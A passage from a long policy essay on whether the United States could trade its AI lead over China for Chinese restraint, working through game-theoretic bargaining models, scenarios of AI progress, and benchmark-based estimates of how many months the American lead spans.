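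Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

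The United States hasn't traded any of its lead in these talks. An exchange of testing methods is among the smallest things it could share. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the administration also moved to tighten its controls by stopping Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely. Bessent argued that American laboratories must preserve their advantage, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This is fairly close to what Anthropic recommended in May.

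Trump said he would sell China older chips, though he would also accept selling none. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip China can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own. If that is right, offering older chips won't persuade China to show much restraint, and the United States would have to offer something it cares about more.

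## The case that a bargain works only when the gap is of middling size

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager find that the follower can be too close to accept a deal, or so far behind that the leader won't keep one. A deal may therefore not be available when Anthropic would bargain with China, which is after the American lead has grown, or when Goldstein and Salib would, which is before it grows. Both proposals assume that it will be. The Centre for the Governance of AI hosts the paper as a preliminary draft from July 2022, and some of its results rest on numerical computation rather than proof.

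### How the model works

Two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with more. Each period, both states decide whether to pay for research. Research produces a discovery with a fixed probability, so the follower can overtake the leader by luck. It can also cause an accident, which harms both states equally, whichever one caused it.

At some point a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance between the states. Neither state knows how many discoveries away it is. Only a discovery beyond the current frontier can be the transformative one, and each has the same chance, so a follower can't win until it has drawn level. The first state to reach transformative AI gains in every later period, and the other loses.

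States also gain from ordinary discoveries. If both states have a discovery, they split its value, and if only the leader has it, the leader keeps all of it. At the end of each period, the leader may share some of its knowledge with the follower. The follower can use this knowledge without risking an accident because the leader has already tested it.

Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and it keeps that last discovery to itself. If the follower does any research, or the leader fails to share, both states race from then on. No outside body enforces the deal, so it lasts only while each state does better by keeping it than by racing.

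Unlike Plan A or MIRI's ban, the deal doesn't slow the leader at all. It removes the follower's accidents and the leader's risk of coming second. The follower gets a steady supply of older technology and in return accepts that it will lose the race.

### When each advance is worth little, and when it is worth more

Stafford and Trager's numerical case uses these values:

- A payment next period is worth 0.95 of the same payment today.
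- Research costs 1 per period and produces a discovery 40 percent of the time.
- Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI.
- A state's research causes accidents that cost each side 0.25 per period on average.
- An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total.
- The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

A follower so far behind that it has no chance of winning will stay out of the race without being paid to if discoveries are worth too little. Research would cost it 1, and its own accidents would cost it another 0.25. It would have a 40 percent chance of making a discovery that the leader already has, and it would keep half of that discovery's value. A payment of 1 in every future period, starting with the next, is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 today, so if a discovery is worth v per period, the research brings in 0.4 × 19 × v/2 = 3.8v. This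 is less than the total cost of 1.25 whenever v is below about 0.33.

That is the first result, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. It also covers a second situation, in which a distant follower would go on racing but the leader shares to avoid the follower's accidents. With the other values unchanged, this situation occurs between about 0.33 and 0.5 under the rules.

When ordinary discoveries are worth more than 0.5 in this example, a leader that is far enough ahead would rather keep its discoveries and accept the race. A deal then needs a follower close enough to worry the leader, but not so close that the follower would rather try to win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find it when discoveries come fast enough, transformative AI is probably some way off, and the stakes of winning are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, as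 at a value of 1.1 in this example, no gap allows a deal.

### The numerical case

At 0.9, the example is inside the Goldilocks range. Stafford and Trager plot how much each side gains or loses by cooperating at each gap, and the plotted values follow from the rules.

Under the deal, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.45 per period to each side, or 8.55 today. Transformative AI is worth 19 to the leader, plus 17.1 for the last discovery, which it doesn't share, and it costs the follower 76. Each period under the deal is therefore worth, on average:

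- to the leader, 0.4 × (0.9 × 8.55 + 0.1 × 36.1) − 1.25 = 3.27;
- to the follower, 0.4 × (0.9 × 8.55 − 0.1 × 76) − 0.25 = −0.21.

The race for transformative AI has a 4 percent chance of ending in any given period. Dividing each side's expected payoff per period by 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 gives the value of the whole deal, 37.2 for the leader and −2.4 for the follower. Since the follower expects to lose overall, it will sign only if racing is worse.

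In a race, both sides pay for research, both cause accidents, and the gap changes with their luck. A leader that breaks the deal after a discovery keeps the older discovery it was due to hand over. Not having to split that discovery's value saves it 0.45 per period, worth 9 when the payments start at once. It also begins the race one step further ahead.

| Gap | Follower: deal | Follower: race | Leader: deal | Leader: breaks the deal | Result |
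|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 33.9 | Follower refuses |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 37.2 | 36.3 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 | Leader refuses |

At a gap of 1, the follower has a good enough chance of winning to prefer the race. At a gap of 2, it doesn't, but the leader still has reason to fear the race. At a gap of 3, the leader gains by breaking the deal, and that gain grows with the gap. The margins are small, and at a gap of 2 the leader gains less than 1 by keeping the deal.

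High stakes make this deal possible. When Stafford and Trager repeat the case with a loser's cost of 1 instead of 4, the follower accepts at every gap because losing isn't so bad, but the leader refuses at every gap for the same reason. This is an argument against waiting for the stakes to fall before negotiating.

The example also partly supports both sides of the disagreement about timing. If the follower is one discovery behind, widening the lead to two makes a deal possible, as Anthropic would expect. Widening it to three makes a deal impossible again, because the leader would refuse.

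### Is six months a middling gap?

The model doesn't specify how long a period is, so the length of a lead in months or years depends on what we assume. The leader makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average, so a gap of 2 is about five periods of work. If a period is a month, that is a five-month lead, close to current estimates of the American lead, and transformative AI is about two years away on average. But a discount factor of 0.95 per month means that governments value a payment a year from now at only 54 percent of the same payment today, which is very impatient. If a period is a year, the discounting looks normal, but the middling gap is five years. The numbers illustrate a mechanism, and Washington can't use them to judge whether its present lead is the right size for a bargain.

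Gan's simulation measures the gap in months, but it models a different agreement, in which both countries stop and each worries that the other will continue in secret. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, and if the follower learns nothing from the leader, a follower with the same compute as the leader must be at least 11.6 months behind for an agreement to start. The minimum falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. So whether a follower is too close for an agreement depends on its compute as well as its lag.

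Gan also finds that an agreement is harder to sustain when the leader is too dominant. If each country would get half the control after a race, the agreement can last 18.9 months. If the leader would get 60 percent, it can last only 2.9 months, because the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, the leader loses interest as the gap widens.

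### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could offer money instead of technology. A single large payment fails because the follower can take it and keep racing. Regular payments look better, since the leader can stop them if the follower cheats. But the leader keeps making discoveries and shares none of them, so the gap grows.

Suppose a follower ten discoveries behind would give up racing even if nobody paid it. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower nine discoveries behind can see that the payments are about to end, so it would rather race now, while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and won't pay at nine either. The same reasoning applies at eight, and so on back to the first payment, so the two sides never make the deal.

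Sharing knowledge avoids this because it leaves the gap unchanged. The follower can still race effectively in ten years, so the leader has the same reason to keep its word as on the first day.

Money works in some of the cases Stafford and Trager examine, including some in which sharing knowledge doesn't. If discoveries are rare, a follower one step from the end can still expect many more payments, so the reasoning above doesn't apply. At a 40 percent chance per period, the next discovery is two and a half periods away on average, but at 5 percent it is 20 periods away. A growing gap also makes a later race less likely, which helps if something unexpected might tempt the follower to resume racing. Sharing knowledge has the clearest advantage over paying money when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off.

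Stafford and Trager also mention compensating the follower by letting it use the technology without learning how it works. Access to an American model would be an example. This would probably work like money here, since a country that rents a model and stops its own research falls further behind every year, until the leader has no reason to keep providing access.

### Compounding and leakage

Stafford and Trager assume that a state's chance of a discovery doesn't depend on how much it already knows, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader except what the leader shares. They don't test either assumption, so what follows is inference from the paper's rules.

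Compounding returns lower the largest gap at which the leader will keep the deal. Suppose that whichever state is ahead makes a discovery 45 percent of the time, while the other stays at 40 percent. The follower still refuses at a gap of 1 and accepts at 2, but the leader now gains by breaking the deal even at a gap of 1, so there is no gap at which both would keep it. At 50 percent, the follower would accept at a gap of 1 too, but the leader still refuses. An advantage of five percentage points is enough to rule out the deal, which suggests that a leader who expects strong compounding will have little interest in this kind of bargain.

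Leakage does roughly the opposite. Suppose a racing follower copies some of the leader's work and so makes a discovery 45 percent of the time when it is behind, while the leader stays at 40 percent. The leader is then willing to keep the deal at any gap, since no lead is safe. But the follower is more confident, and accepts only when it is at least three discoveries behind. The range of gaps where a deal works therefore starts higher and has no upper limit. This calculation assumes that copying helps only a follower that is doing its own research. If knowledge also leaks to a follower that has stopped, the leader is offering something the follower would get anyway. The deal is then worth less to the follower, so a country that wants to trade its technology has to protect it first.

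China probably benefits from leakage and the United States from compounding, so the two corrections work in opposite directions. If they are about equally strong, the middle range may be roughly where Stafford and Trager put it. If compounding is becoming the stronger effect, the middle range may be closing.

### States that can't deliver and gaps nobody can see

The model treats each state as a single actor, but American AI knowledge belongs mostly to companies, which may not want to share it. In the numerical case, a follower two discoveries behind does better by racing if more than about 6 percent of the promised discoveries fail to arrive. If the Chinese government couldn't stop all of its own developers, the leader would also get less than the deal promised. These failures narrow the range of workable gaps from both ends (this too is an inference) and would rule out a deal that works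 at only one gap.

Both sides also have to agree on what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest a list of milestones that the leader would disclose on a schedule. They also test cases where one side can't see what the other is doing. In one, the follower can do research in secret, but using a discovery or having an accident would reveal the research. For some parameter values, the follower gains by cheating and the deal collapses. It doesn't gain when, for example, transformative AI is far away or accidents are very harmful.

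In the other version, the follower can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. This can work, but after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing to hand over, and the follower can't tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager add that being able to cheat a little might help, because it makes followers more willing to sign.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a similar problem with two firms that share the risk of a disaster, though they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. The firms can both hold back without sharing knowledge, because each threatens to race if the other does. If each sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Restraint never holds when the danger is low, and it holds when the danger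 is high, however long the delay. When the danger is moderate, restraint holds only if the delay is short enough. Such a delay is realistic, because American and Chinese companies both keep unreleased models.

More information doesn't always help, however. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states which learn they are far apart compete less, while states which learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, openness about capabilities makes the race in their model safer, unless even a small advantage almost decides the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a contrary result, that more uncertainty about the gap makes a moratorium stable in more cases. An accurate measurement would help a bargain like Stafford and Trager's if it showed a middling gap, but if it showed a very small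 one, the follower might decide to race after all.

### Whether either side would really race

The deal depends on the threat of a race. In the model that threat is easy to carry out, because accidents do damage but are never fatal, and transformative AI is safe for whoever gets it. If a race could kill everyone, both sides would have more reason to sign, which should widen the range of gaps that allow a deal. But the threat to restart the race would be less credible.

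In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent in a 36-month joint pause, so a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than start racing again. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it from cheating. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, which makes a race less dangerous. Stafford and Trager's bargain would have a similar difficulty if its parties feared AI as much as some people who recommend agreements do. The parties would then need a punishment milder than an unlimited race, such as suspending sharing or resuming research for a short period.

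## The case that a frontier lead is worth little

The positions described so far mostly assume that the first country to build the most powerful AI gains a great deal. Some people doubt this because they expect AI's benefits to be limited or slow to arrive, and expect followers to copy each advance cheaply. How widely a country uses AI would then matter more than how early it makes each advance. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that leads on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, change hands monthly and bring no lasting advantage. "Monthly" exaggerates how often China passes the United States, which most estimates put some months ahead. But if those months are worth little, the United States has little to guard or sell.

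### Eight possible futures

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who built AI systems for the American government, have sorted the possibilities in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They think every confident AI policy rests on hidden answers to three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress levels off for a long time and stays uneven across tasks?
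- Are breakthroughs easy to copy?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and planning to copy American advances later?

The answers combine into eight futures. Sullivan and Feldman suggest an American strategy for each, but they don't work out what Washington could sell to Beijing, so the last column below is inference.

| AI progress | Copying | China | Sullivan and Feldman's view | Inferred for negotiated sharing |
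|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | A restraint agreement is plausible but fragile | China would give most for a share, and a confident leader would be least willing to sell |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States can slow down alone | A promise of benefits might keep China from starting to race |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Restraint is hard to enforce but more viable | Technology buys little, but each side can offer restraint |
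| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Holding back is more attractive but risky | The United States could slow down if China stays out |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Export controls remain useful | Access has a commercial price and might buy narrow promises |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Give partners access and keep key parts at home | China may pay for access, but Washington needs little restraint from it |
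| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Publish or widely license safe versions | There is almost nothing to sell to China |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Open-source models probably dominate | There is almost nothing to sell to China |

A frontier lead is worth little in every respect only if AI is both bounded and easy to copy. The United States would then gain very little from secrecy and might publish its models to win users abroad. China would get the same models without promising anything. If AI is bounded but hard to copy, the lead lasts and brings better medicines and more productive industries. China might pay for access to these, but it wouldn't close its own AI programme to get them.

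Easily copied superintelligence is a problem for the view that a lead is worth little. The lead couldn't last, but Sullivan and Feldman think that letting a rival have superintelligence first, even briefly, would leave the United States vulnerable. They would therefore keep racing while building defences. They also think the danger might make both governments more willing to sign an agreement on restraint, since neither wants terrorists or rogue states to get such systems.

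The reason copying is easy also matters. If China can make good enough chips of its own, Sullivan and Feldman see almost no use for American chip controls. If China instead relies on distillation and theft, the controls still give the United States some time. Washington could then also make copying harder by protecting American laboratories better, which would give China a reason to bargain for a lead that is otherwise hardly worth offering.

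China may not be racing at present. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it is building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of them reportedly stand unused. A shortage of good chips could explain some of this. The article also finds little public evidence that the Chinese state regards a breakthrough to human-level AI as a serious medium-term threat. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, wants China to win over third countries with open-source models and low prices. A country with that strategy could promise not to race without giving up much, but Washington would gain little from the promise. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so China would probably stop wanting to keep the promise just when it became valuable.

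Even someone who thinks the lead is probably worth little should hesitate to give it away. If the lead is worth 1 when AI is bounded and easy to copy, and 100 when AI leads to superintelligence that is hard to copy, a person who is 95 percent sure of the first case should value it at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. Sullivan and Feldman don't make this calculation, but they similarly advise the government to plan for the future it thinks most likely, protect itself against the worst ones, and note which policies it can reverse. Guarding the lead also has drawbacks, including lost chip sales and a stronger Chinese effort to replace American suppliers, and at 5.95 these could outweigh the benefit.

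### Wide use against early invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the main historical case that adopting technology widely matters more than inventing it. Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, follows economic historians who attribute Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution more to the spread of iron machinery through the whole economy than to its inventors and cotton industry, the usual explanation. Britain's rivals trained better scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes that taught applied mechanics to many more people. After 1870 the United States was best at adopting new technology. It didn't make the most sophisticated machinery, but it used machine tools in almost every industry, and by 1907 American manufacturing had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German manufacturing.

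In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that adoption takes so long because someone has to build products from a new method, and then firms have to change how they work. Electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after redesigning their buildings around production lines and retraining their workers.

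With delays like these, a head start of a few months makes little difference. Suppose one country gets a tool six months before another but takes 15 years to get it into half of its firms, while the other takes 12 years from the day it gets the tool. The second country reaches half of its firms two and a half years earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the survey is weak evidence about the present. But the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, accepted in 2026 that American growth and unemployment still looked ordinary.

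They add that their argument holds even if AI research speeds up without limit, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from using AI. If they are right, compounding returns could widen the capability gap enormously without making the leader much richer. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that effects that start gradually needn't stay gradual. I think the historical argument depends on this point, because steam engines and dynamos couldn't design their successors or take over the work of reorganising a factory, and AI might do both. A RAND report on early leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as able as people, describes the same disagreement among economists. One side expects rivals to invest and imitate until the lead erodes, and the other thinks AGI may differ enough from earlier technologies for a lead to become permanent.

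If adoption matters most, the United States may be further ahead than its lead in models suggests. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding reported that more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over double the Chinese rate. He also split a global innovation index for 2020 into measures of invention and adoption. China's average world rank was close to the American one for invention (13.8 against 11.9) but well behind it for adoption (47.2 against 26.9). These figures are old and mostly measure things other than AI. In the same testimony, Ding repeated his estimate that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". The gap is now some months, which counts against that estimate but fits his broader claim that no country can monopolise a foundational technology.

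This kind of lead is hard to trade because China can't acquire a workforce that knows how to use AI through a deal or by theft. Ding recommends that the United States spend on community colleges and on centres that help small firms adopt new technology. A government that followed this advice would have less to negotiate about.

*Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud 2026), a student paper from Georgetown, extends the argument to other countries. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China's share of the world market for language models rose from about 3 to about 13 percent, with the largest gains in developing countries and in countries with closer ties to Beijing. Masoud wants Washington to finance data centres and cloud services abroad so that those countries have an American alternative. But R1 was both cheap and close to the best American models of its time. A cheap model two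 years behind would probably have won fewer users, so a frontier lead may help a country get its models adopted. Ding himself told the Senate that whoever pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it. Wide use also takes a lot of chips, so export controls can slow Chinese adoption as well as Chinese research.

The larger gap in the argument concerns security. Ding said in 2023 that his testimony had less bearing on military power, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Military adoption can also be slow, and Ding writes in his newsletter ChinAI that armed forces would have to change how they are organised. He argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for urgent controls looks different. That argument doesn't cover uses of AI that armed forces can adopt without reorganising.

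### Mythos and the value of being first

A hacker can use a better tool the day he gets it. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it let a group of companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Some people doubted that Mythos was so dangerous, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez faire on AI yes to a light touch* points out that the participating companies seemed to believe it was.

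The government did too, eventually. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos in June, barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, and lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Even David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who dismisses most such fears, conceded that these cyber risks were "more on the real side".

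This is the best evidence that a lead of months can be valuable. Whoever had Mythos first could use it to repair their own software or attack someone else's, without waiting decades for the benefit. But the public record is mostly about repair, so the value of such a model to an attacker is less certain.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker skips the slow process of adoption. But they think hostile states can match frontier abilities within months and that open-weight models are only months behind, so withholding a model gains a few months at most. They would use that time to build resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and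 they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders may have needed only a few weeks against Mythos. If so, the useful length of a lead depends on how long defence takes. If repairs take eight weeks, a two-month lead protects a country about as well as a six-month lead. Against biological threats, a six-month lead might not be enough, because vaccines, stockpiles and protective equipment take much longer to prepare. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would then be worth much more.

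The advantage can also outlast the lead. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are poorly defended, and many won't repair their systems in eight weeks. An attacker could use a short period to steal files or leave itself a hidden way back in, and it would keep those after its rival had an equal model. Each new model may also open another period of advantage, so a country that stays six months ahead would nearly always have some ability its rival lacks, though each such advantage would be temporary.

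The leader can therefore trade early access for something it wants, but the access soon loses its value. The United States could, for example, warn China about flaws in software that both countries use, a few weeks before anyone publishes the repairs. (None of these writers proposes this.) Washington would lose little if it meant to have the flaws repaired anyway, although it would give up the chance to exploit them, and China could use the warning to attack systems that hadn't been repaired yet. China would offer little in return for one warning, since it expects to have a similar model within months. It might offer more for a standing arrangement that covered each new model, but only for as long as it expected the United States to stay ahead.

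## How large the American lead is and how long it would last

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American models, judged by public releases. Some figures from the same year are much smaller, and a government that relied on them would give up its lead for too little in return.

### Three percent or eight months

The smallest figure for the American lead is 3 percent, from an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, as described in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Bloomberg's analysts compare the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a public ranking of models by their performance on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year, 9 percent in May and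 6 percent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). However, only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and the report's author, Robert Lea, cautioned that such rankings shift.

In May, CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had put another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Using a method from school testing, CAISI assumed that each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. It then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

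This method also explains how a large difference in ability can look like a gap of a few percentage points on easy tasks. On CAISI's scale, every 400 additional points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten (the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a hard task 80 percent of the time, V4 Pro should solve it 22 percent of the time. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99.5 percent of the time, V4 Pro should succeed 93 percent of the time.

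CAISI's results show a similar pattern. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. The gaps were larger on other tests, where V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 respectively scored 32 and 71 percent on cybersecurity, 44 and 78 percent on moving software between programming languages, and 46 and 79 percent on abstract puzzles. LiveBench's top scores are in the low 80s, so not all its questions are easy, but a difference of 2.3 points on it still doesn't correspond to any fixed number of months.

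Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI, by contrast, chose its benchmarks in advance and included tests that weren't public. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that a remarkable number of laboratories raise their scores by buying training data for the benchmarks they are behind on, so American scores are probably inflated too.

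CAISI doesn't seem to have handicapped the Chinese models, though it belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI used the developer's own prompt on mathematics problems, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10 percent. It found the model, released in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That makes the lead about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

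### Turning points into months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. Epoch AI also compared American and Chinese models directly. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

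We can use Epoch's list of scores to convert a capability gap in points into a lead in months. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The best American model on the list that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. The first American model to score at least 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lead was five months. The table shows the same calculation for the best Chinese model at two earlier dates.

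| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score as high | Lead | Gap to the best American model that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months | 7.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months | 6.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.1 months | 6.1 points |

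On these figures, the lead shrank by more than two months over the winter, while the gap in points barely changed after January. Progress at the American frontier had sped up, so a six-point gap corresponded to less time.

The conversion from points to months is rough because the best score rises in jumps. After GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, the best score hardly rose until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, and then it rose by about nine points in five months. A Chinese model that scored 150 in late April 2026 was therefore eight and a half months behind if we count from when an American model first reached that score, but only five months behind if we count from when the Americans moved past it. This may be why Epoch reports an average lag of four months but also compares the average gap in points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

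The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put the model eight and a half months behind, while one at the top would put it ahead of every American model's central score on the day of its release. The American scores have similarly wide ranges. Some of the errors are probably common to all the models, so the uncertainty about the lead should be smaller than these ranges imply, but it is still at least a month or two.

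### Models that the rankings leave out

Epoch's four-month gap is between open and closed models, which isn't quite the same as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps were about the same in spring 2026, because the best Chinese model on Epoch's list was open-weight and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower. But in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. If Chinese companies start to keep their best models closed, comparisons based on open models will make China look further behind than it is.

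American release dates cause a similar problem. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. A Chinese model that matched it in October would be four months behind counting from Mythos's release, but eight months behind counting from when Anthropic first had it. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so an outsider can't be sure whether release dates understate or overstate the American lead.

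Counting the restricted model Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead in CAISI's July tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The best model on general release, GPT-5.5, scored 41 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

An average lag can also hide specific tasks the follower can't do yet. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's newest model on a simulated attack against a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its own choosing on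 the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. A government that cares mainly about cyberattacks would find the American lead more valuable than the overall averages suggest.

### Whether the lead is shrinking

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and within a week several people had declared the American lead nearly over. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model had "all but erased" it. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. (The article discloses that Alibaba, whose new model Chow also mentions, owns the newspaper.) These claims had some basis. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, and the model beat OpenAI's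 GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The two institutes' cyber results, which appeared the day after Chow's article, suggested that the lead was larger than these claims implied.

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models. The article also quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". The lead is likely to keep shrinking whenever a strong Chinese model comes out and growing again with each American release. Someone who measures it only on the days when strong Chinese models come out will think it is vanishing.

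The Artificial Analysis index moved even more. In August the best Chinese models scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By late November the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot's newer model presumably isn't worse than its older one, which had scored 60, so much of the fall must come from a change in method. Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do less well. American companies had also released better models in the meantime. We can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed to the gap's growth from 3 points to 18, so we can infer little from it about how many months the lead gained.

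Tom's Hardware cites three estimates of the gap. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The third is a forecast that the gap might reach nine months if American companies prevent distillation and Chinese companies lose access to rented chips. None of the 2026 measurements reaches 12 months, the bottom of the range that Anthropic wants.

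Together, the measurements suggest that the lead has moved between about four and eight months over the year, with no clear trend. It may have shrunk in the first half and grown in the second. Individual companies lose their leads much faster. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year, and that no model since has held it for much more than three months.

These swings could affect a negotiation, because a bargain is easiest when each side is pessimistic about its own prospects. An American official would probably have valued the lead less after reading the July headlines than after reading the November figures. A Chinese official would have had the opposite reaction.

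### From a lead to a catch-up time

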